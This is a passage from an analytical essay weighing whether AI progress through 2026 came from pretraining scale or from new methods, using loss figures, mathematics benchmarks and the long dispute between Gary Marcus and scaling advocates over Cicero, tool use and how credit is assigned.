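Pachocki can explain the results in the table, because he thinks later training mostly harnesses intelligence that pretraining has already produced. On this view, o3 is better than GPT-4o at using much the same underlying ability. Raschka (2026) similarly says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software, or harness, lets the model apply it. This may well be right, but it makes the argument from loss to AGI harder to test. If a model with a low loss disappoints, someone can always say that its developers haven't yet learned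 to harness its intelligence.

### Why loss fell so fast in 2026

The argument also needs loss to keep falling, and OpenAI's figures show that it has. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's code, GPT-4 about 0.91 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. In terms of the typical probability given to the right token,

GPT-4: e^(−0.91) ≈ 40%
GPT-6.2 Astra: e^(−0.761) ≈ 47%

These percentages are approximate, because OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for this.

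The fall was very uneven. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

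Because these figures track loss by date, they don't confirm the loss claim, and Raschka would still like to see a graph with computing power along the bottom. A scaling law gives a smooth curve, so a sudden bend means that either the computing power or the method changed abruptly. If scale were the whole explanation, a year's fall at the new rate, from 0.90 to 0.744, would need

(0.90 / 0.744)^(1/0.048) ≈ 50 times the compute

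on the 2020 formula. That formula describes older methods and different text, so 50 is only a rough guide, but it is a very large increase for one year.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power with which to exploit it. Brockman described the model that OpenAI finished around March 2026 in much the same way, as two years of research coming to fruition. If this is right, the steep part of the graph is partly a delayed version of progress that would otherwise have been gradual, and both scale and new methods contributed to it.

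Anthropic's figures give more reason to credit the methods. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, so these models used at most about 320 times as many. Under the 2020 formula, an increase of that size would lower the loss by about a quarter. Kaplan says that better algorithms have become the main source of growth in capability. He adds that computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. An advocate can fairly call that use of computing power scaling, though the 2020 curves didn't describe it.

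Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's graph comes partly from how the company measured loss. OpenAI tested its models on code, and if a developer trains a new model on more code, loss on code will fall faster than loss on other text. The sample was also small. However, Ivanov got nearly the same results for open models whether he tested them on code, web pages or other text.

Anthropic published its own losses in December, and they show a much gentler bend. Its loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November:

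before: (0.313 − 0.250) / 3.1 years ≈ 0.020 a year
after: (0.250 − 0.225) / 0.6 years ≈ 0.042 a year

The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared, but the changes in how fast those losses fell can be. Anthropic's rate of decline roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. The acceleration is probably real, but OpenAI's increase is probably so large in large part because its loss had fallen slowly in the preceding years.

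### What the mathematics scores add

Test scores leave much less doubt about the capability claim. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Models were clearly still improving, whatever the cause.

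How much falling loss contributed to it is less clear. For about the first half of those 14 months, OpenAI's loss was still falling at the old, slow rate. According to 机器之心, METR also found that the rise in overall capability scores had not sped up nearly as much as the fall in loss. If each reduction in loss improved capability more than the last, we would expect the scores to have sped up more than the loss. Perhaps reinforcement learning had kept the scores rising while pretraining was stuck, so their pace changed less when pretraining recovered.

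Two accelerations in AI capabilities have been explained by causes other than larger pretraining runs. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The comment suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code.

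Even the effect of reinforcement learning is difficult to isolate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began to use more of it in the same few months that models started to reason in writing and to spend more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI found an acceleration on other measures but none on WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. It suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. If so, part of the acceleration was specific to the kinds of task that developers trained models on, most clearly mathematics problems with checkable answers.

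### Why success does not isolate scale

The systems of 2026 combine larger scale with reinforcement learning, long reasoning, better data, more efficient algorithms, and software that lets a model use tools. To find out how much one of these contributed, researchers have to change it while keeping the others fixed.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated the separate effects of better text and better model-building recipes on training efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, because the training texts differed too much for loss to be comparable. Better text had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times. Amodei, who put the quality of data on his list of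 ingredients, could take this as support. A critic could answer that people had to work out how to choose and clean the text, which is not the same as adding more of it.

Their largest models used 10¹⁹ calculations, about a ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ that McCandlish mentioned, and the results may not carry over. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods do little for small models and a lot for large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a new architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ calculations and 4 times at 10²⁵. A developer who adopts it while scaling from the smaller budget to the larger gets

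new method alone: 1.1 times
scale alone: 100,000 times
the two multiplied: 110,000 times
both together: 4 × 100,000 = 400,000 times

The remaining factor of about 3.6 appears only when the developer has both the idea and the scale, so an advocate and a critic could each claim it without making a mistake. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 may well be of this kind, because reinforcement learning does little for a model that hasn't already learned enough to find some right answers.

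All of this fits the scale-plus-ideas claim but doesn't yet show that it is true, because the claim predicts AGI, and a nearly perfect score in mathematics is not AGI on most definitions. Still, someone who thought in 2024 that progress was about to stop should now think AGI considerably more likely. Even Pachocki, who makes the most prominent current argument from falling loss, expects much of the progress to come from new ideas. He thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to make them.

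The scale-alone claim has not had a proper test. The successes of 2026 don't confirm it, since the systems contain so much besides scale, or refute it, since a much larger version of GPT-3 might eventually have reached the same results at a far higher price. GPT-4.5 is the nearest thing to an experiment, and its 10 extra points suggest that a larger pretraining run still helped in early 2025, though less than reinforcement learning did. A proper test would train a model with the design and kind of data that OpenAI used in 2020, using as much computing power as any company now has but no reinforcement learning or tools, and then try it on the problems in FrontierMath. Companies have little reason to run this test, because it would be very expensive and almost certainly produce a worse model than they already had.

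## The same charge turned on the critics

Advocates accuse critics of the same tactic. They say that critics announce the failure of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which all these models depend, and then defend only the claim that a language model alone is not enough. Marcus is the best person to test this on because he has published so much criticism with dates attached.

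In July 2025, a Hacker News commenter responded to one of Marcus's essays with "motte, meet bailey". The commenter thought Marcus had always called language models the wrong approach, but now seemed to be claiming only that a model able to run code counts as neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Three people replied with quotations, the earliest from 2001, in which Marcus called for this combination. The commenter thanked each of them and reported changing their view of his position.

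That version of the charge collapsed within one thread. A better version concerns the word "wall".

### What the 2022 essay claimed

The title of Marcus's 2022 Nautilus article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, is bolder than its text, in which he wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and were perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper which found that larger models of this kind were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

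Much of the essay argues for hybrids. In a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep learning entries by three to one. Marcus suspected it won because the game generates a new dungeon every time, so a player can't rely on memorized positions. But he didn't recommend symbols alone, which he said had done badly at recognizing images and speech. He noted that modern spell-checkers use both approaches, and that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with a search method from the late 1950s. So he already counted search as symbolic in 2022 and did not broaden his definition after tools had made language models better.

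His claim that deep learning would turn out to be "only a tiny part of what we need to build" for trustworthy AI is harder to defend now. Someone can want neural networks in the mixture and still badly misjudge how much they will contribute.

### Whether Marcus retreated

Marcus says he never wanted to drop deep learning. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, the July 2025 essay that Hacker News was discussing, he calls the claim that he did a "commonly-repeated strawman". His earlier texts support him. In a 2018 paper he wrote, "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning", and compared it to a power screwdriver, useful but only one tool among many. If the bold claim is that the field should give up neural networks, the charge fails on the first condition.

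The charge is much more convincing if the bold claim is that deep learning is running out of progress. Three months after the essay, Marcus called it "basically accurate" in a reply to Alexander and explained that the wall was "the stuff that isn't scaling". He meant the tasks in BIG-bench on which larger models did no better. By that definition, deep learning can be hitting a wall as long as some ability isn't improving, even if most are. Most readers of the title surely took it to mean something stronger.

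Marcus's later descriptions of the essay are also narrower than its title. After GPT-4 came out, a reader of his Substack argued that such a large advance over GPT-3 had refuted the title. In the same discussion, Marcus said his claim had been that deep learning was not bringing us AGI. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was "about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI", and in July 2025 he wrote that it had argued against relying on pretraining alone. The essay does contain these claims, but it also suggests that returns were already diminishing, which is a claim about the next few models and not only about AGI.

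This meets the second condition, and mostly the third, since he presents the narrower claim as what the essay was about. The fourth requires him to have kept or resumed the bold claim. Looking back after two years, Marcus wrote in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns". In July 2024, he made a bold forecast in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI "will soon flame out", and immediately followed it with a smaller one, that it wouldn't completely disappear.

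The charge nearly fits Marcus. It is weakest on the first condition, because he hedged his claim about limits and set out the hybrid view in the essay itself, before anyone had challenged him. De Freitas also put a slogan and its qualifications in the same text, and anyone who excuses him for that reason should excuse Marcus too.

Marcus's most recent case, made in November 2026, is mostly financial. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argued that models are too expensive and unreliable to be profitable. He allowed that they may be improving, but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify trillions in investment. He has made the financial argument alongside the technical one since August 2023, which suggests that it is not another retreat.

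### Cicero

In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. A good player has to make alliances and sometimes break them. Meta reported that Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, scored more than twice their average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

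Marcus and Davis explained in Communications of the ACM how Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing program, worked. One part used game theory to choose moves. Another part, a language model, wrote messages to the other players. It had been trained on billions of words and then on messages from human games, and a filter removed any of its messages that were false or made no sense. Experts had rated thousands of messages by hand, and the developers had built datasets to correct particular faults, such as miscounting the pieces on the board. Marcus and Davis called the program "hardly a poster child for simply making ever bigger models".

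They made cautious claims about Cicero, describing only some aspects of it as neurosymbolic, such as the way it linked an ordinary sentence to the symbols for a move. They also doubted that the design would be useful elsewhere. Developers could retrain AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, on a larger Go board with very little work, because it learns by playing itself. To retrain Cicero for a changed version of Diplomacy, they would first have to wait for people to play another 125,000 games.

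Branwen credited scale. In an online discussion that week, he said that while writing *The Scaling Hypothesis* he had predicted such a result would come soon, whereas the researchers themselves had expected to need at least a decade. He was right about at least one of them. Noam Brown, who worked on Cicero before he joined OpenAI, recalled in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* that in 2019 he had thought success would take ten years. A good forecast counts in Branwen's favour, but it doesn't show which part of the program was responsible for the result.

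He also argued that Cicero's language model would have been among the largest neural networks in existence three years earlier, and that its developers had fine-tuned it on 128 to 256 GPUs. (Another commenter on the same result thought it showed what *small* language models could do.) As for the hand-built parts, he didn't think they were critical, since the filter removed only 15.5% of messages. But Meta says that Cicero sent an average of 130 messages a game. If those are the ones that passed the filter, then

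messages proposed: 130 / (1 − 0.155) ≈ 154
messages blocked: 154 − 130 = 24 a game

Two dozen absurd or self-defeating messages could easily lose a player an ally. Someone would have to run Cicero without the filter to find out.

Branwen's more general objection was that people can always improve a large model by adding something built by hand, and then credit the addition. He said an argument of that kind explains everything "while predicting nothing". He thought Cicero would be a victory for neurosymbolic AI only if everything it used had been available in, say, 2015. The AI safety researcher he was arguing with replied that both theories could be made to explain Cicero and that it was a clear victory for neither.

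The researcher had the stronger argument, because Branwen's standard is one-sided. Marcus's hybrids include a neural network, and the 2015 rule would not let them use a good one. Cicero fails that rule, but it also fails an equally strict rule for the other side, which would count it as a victory for scale only if it had played as well without its planning module.

### Counting tools as symbols

The dispute arose again when developers let language models write and run computer code. Marcus argued in the July 2025 essay that this makes a model neurosymbolic by definition, because a Python interpreter follows explicit rules, and he quoted the AI researcher François Chollet in support. He also cited a chart that xAI had shown with Grok 4, in which scores on a difficult benchmark were much higher with tools than without them, and the scores without tools were levelling off as training grew.

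The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model write software, had leaked by April 2026. That month, Marcus's post *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* described a central piece of the code as 3,167 lines long, with 486 branch points, much of it a large set of if-then rules. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." In May, Marcus (2026) called the program's success "complete vindication for everything I have said since 2001".

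Marcus deserves some credit. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a G7 audience in 2018 that recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Companies have since surrounded their models with programs, and anyone who shared Hinton's view should admit that it was wrong. Marcus also doesn't overstate what the programs can do. He writes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the neurosymbolic approach is "not a panacea", and he doubts that attaching an interpreter to a language model is the right way to combine the two.

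But the leaked code can't show why Claude Code works well. If the rules were the main reason, a model from 2022 should do nearly as well inside the same software, and Marcus offers no such comparison. His definition is also very broad. One of his readers pointed out that OpenAI had used simple text matching to check GPT-3's output for unsuitable material, and Marcus himself suspects that GPT-4 was not a pure language model because its safeguards included symbolic filters. If adding a filter means a system is no longer pure, hardly any chatbot the public has used was pure, and the claim that pure models are insufficient has little bearing on the products people have.

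A Hacker News commenter argued that an interpreter isn't part of the machine that learns, so using one doesn't make a model symbolic, just as using Python doesn't make a person symbolic. Another called the July 2025 essay "a surrender". Marcus had written that OpenAI began "quietly" in 2023, but a third commenter recalled that the company had publicly demonstrated a code-writing version of GPT-3 in 2021.

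Even with a fair comparison, both sides could still claim most of the credit, as with the architecture in Davidson's example that helps large models far more than small ones. Suppose that two models take a test with and without tools, and score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 10% | 12% |
| Larger model | 30% | 60% |

The whole improvement is 50 points. An advocate can add the tools first:

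tools: 12 − 10 = 2 points
scale: 60 − 12 = 48 points

A critic can enlarge the model first:

scale: 30 − 10 = 20 points
tools: 60 − 30 = 30 points

Game theorists would average the two orders, which credits 34 points to scale and 16 to tools, but this is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't show what caused the gain.

### Testing models that were already out of date

Another criticism is that Marcus denies abilities that models already have. In early 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong described what its writer saw as a pattern. Marcus published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 solved most of them. He published 15 more that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Then he gave the free version of ChatGPT a series of requests, found errors, and wrote of AGI as "the madness of crowds". When he asked for a table of every US state with its population, area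 and median income, the model left several states out.

The writer gave the same request to o1, which cost $20 a month, and it listed all 50. The free version used a model from May 2024 that did not reason at length before answering, so its errors were poor evidence about the best models of 2025. This is a good criticism, but the writer tested it loosely. The writer tried only questions that the weaker model had failed, which is the flaw Davis had found in Alexander's test of GPT-3. Marcus's next question was also changed, from vowels in the names of Canadian provinces to vowels in the names of US states.

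The writer agreed with Marcus that AI agents weren't yet working well. Testing a free chatbot is also reasonable if we want to know what most of the public is using. The two later talked on Twitter, which the writer said eased the tension a little. Other forum users disagreed about whether Marcus admits mistakes when people raise them politely.

Later that year he argued that reasoning models fail as well. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, republished by Communications of the ACM, he discussed a study in which Apple researchers gave them puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models broke down at about eight discs, which take at least

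2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves

A model that got each move right 99% of the time would complete only about 8% of puzzles that take 255 moves. A model can therefore fail because it makes rare mistakes, as well as because it doesn't know the method. When another group let o3 write code for these puzzles, it did much better, and Marcus counted that as evidence for symbolic methods.

Marcus could do the same with the table of states. In the July 2025 essay, he wrote that reasoning models borrow from classical AI when they search through several solutions and combine the results. The LessWrong writer described o1 as a language model with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. So both sides can claim the improvement that answered Marcus's criticism.

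### Naming the components beforehand

Most of the important components could count as either scale or new ideas, which lets both sides claim every result. They could stop doing this by saying in advance how they would classify each component.

| Component | Reason to count it as scale | Reason to count it as symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Long written reasoning | It spends more computing power on each answer | It resembles classical search |
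| Python interpreter | The model learns through training when to use it | It executes explicit rules |
| Hand-written control software | Weak, unless larger models turn out to need less of it | People wrote the rules |
| Lean, a program that checks proofs | It supplies checkable problems for more reinforcement learning | It is a system of formal logic |

Results in mathematics show how much this choice matters. In July 2024 Marcus presented two hybrid systems, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, as signs of where AI was going. A year later an OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with no external aids, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* In May 2026 another OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI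 and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) printed an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who said the model had done this without the intricate scaffolding of most earlier systems.

If only external tools count as symbolic, these results fit Branwen's prediction that larger and simpler systems overtake hybrids within a few years. If long reasoning counts too, the models that produced these results are hybrids, and no leading model could now be evidence against Marcus. He was fair to print Newport's remark, but he hasn't said which definition of "symbolic" he would apply.

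OpenAI's release of October 2026, with results on 372 open problems, can't yet be counted as evidence for either side. Marcus (2026) wrote the next day in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system might be a real step toward AGI or just "a clever leveraging of Lean" and synthetic data. He complained that OpenAI hadn't said whether the model wrote each proof in one attempt or worked back and forth with Lean, the proof checker. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and that only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. They estimated that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents on each problem. But that estimate leaves out training, where Lean may have mattered most.

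Marcus and an advocate of scaling could usefully agree on a set of unsolved problems before the next model appears. OpenAI would run that model on them with and without Lean, then repeat both runs with a smaller model trained in the same way. Marcus and the advocate would each write down the four scores they expected and whether they count long reasoning as part of scaling. Only OpenAI can do these runs, so advocates have as much reason as Marcus to request them.
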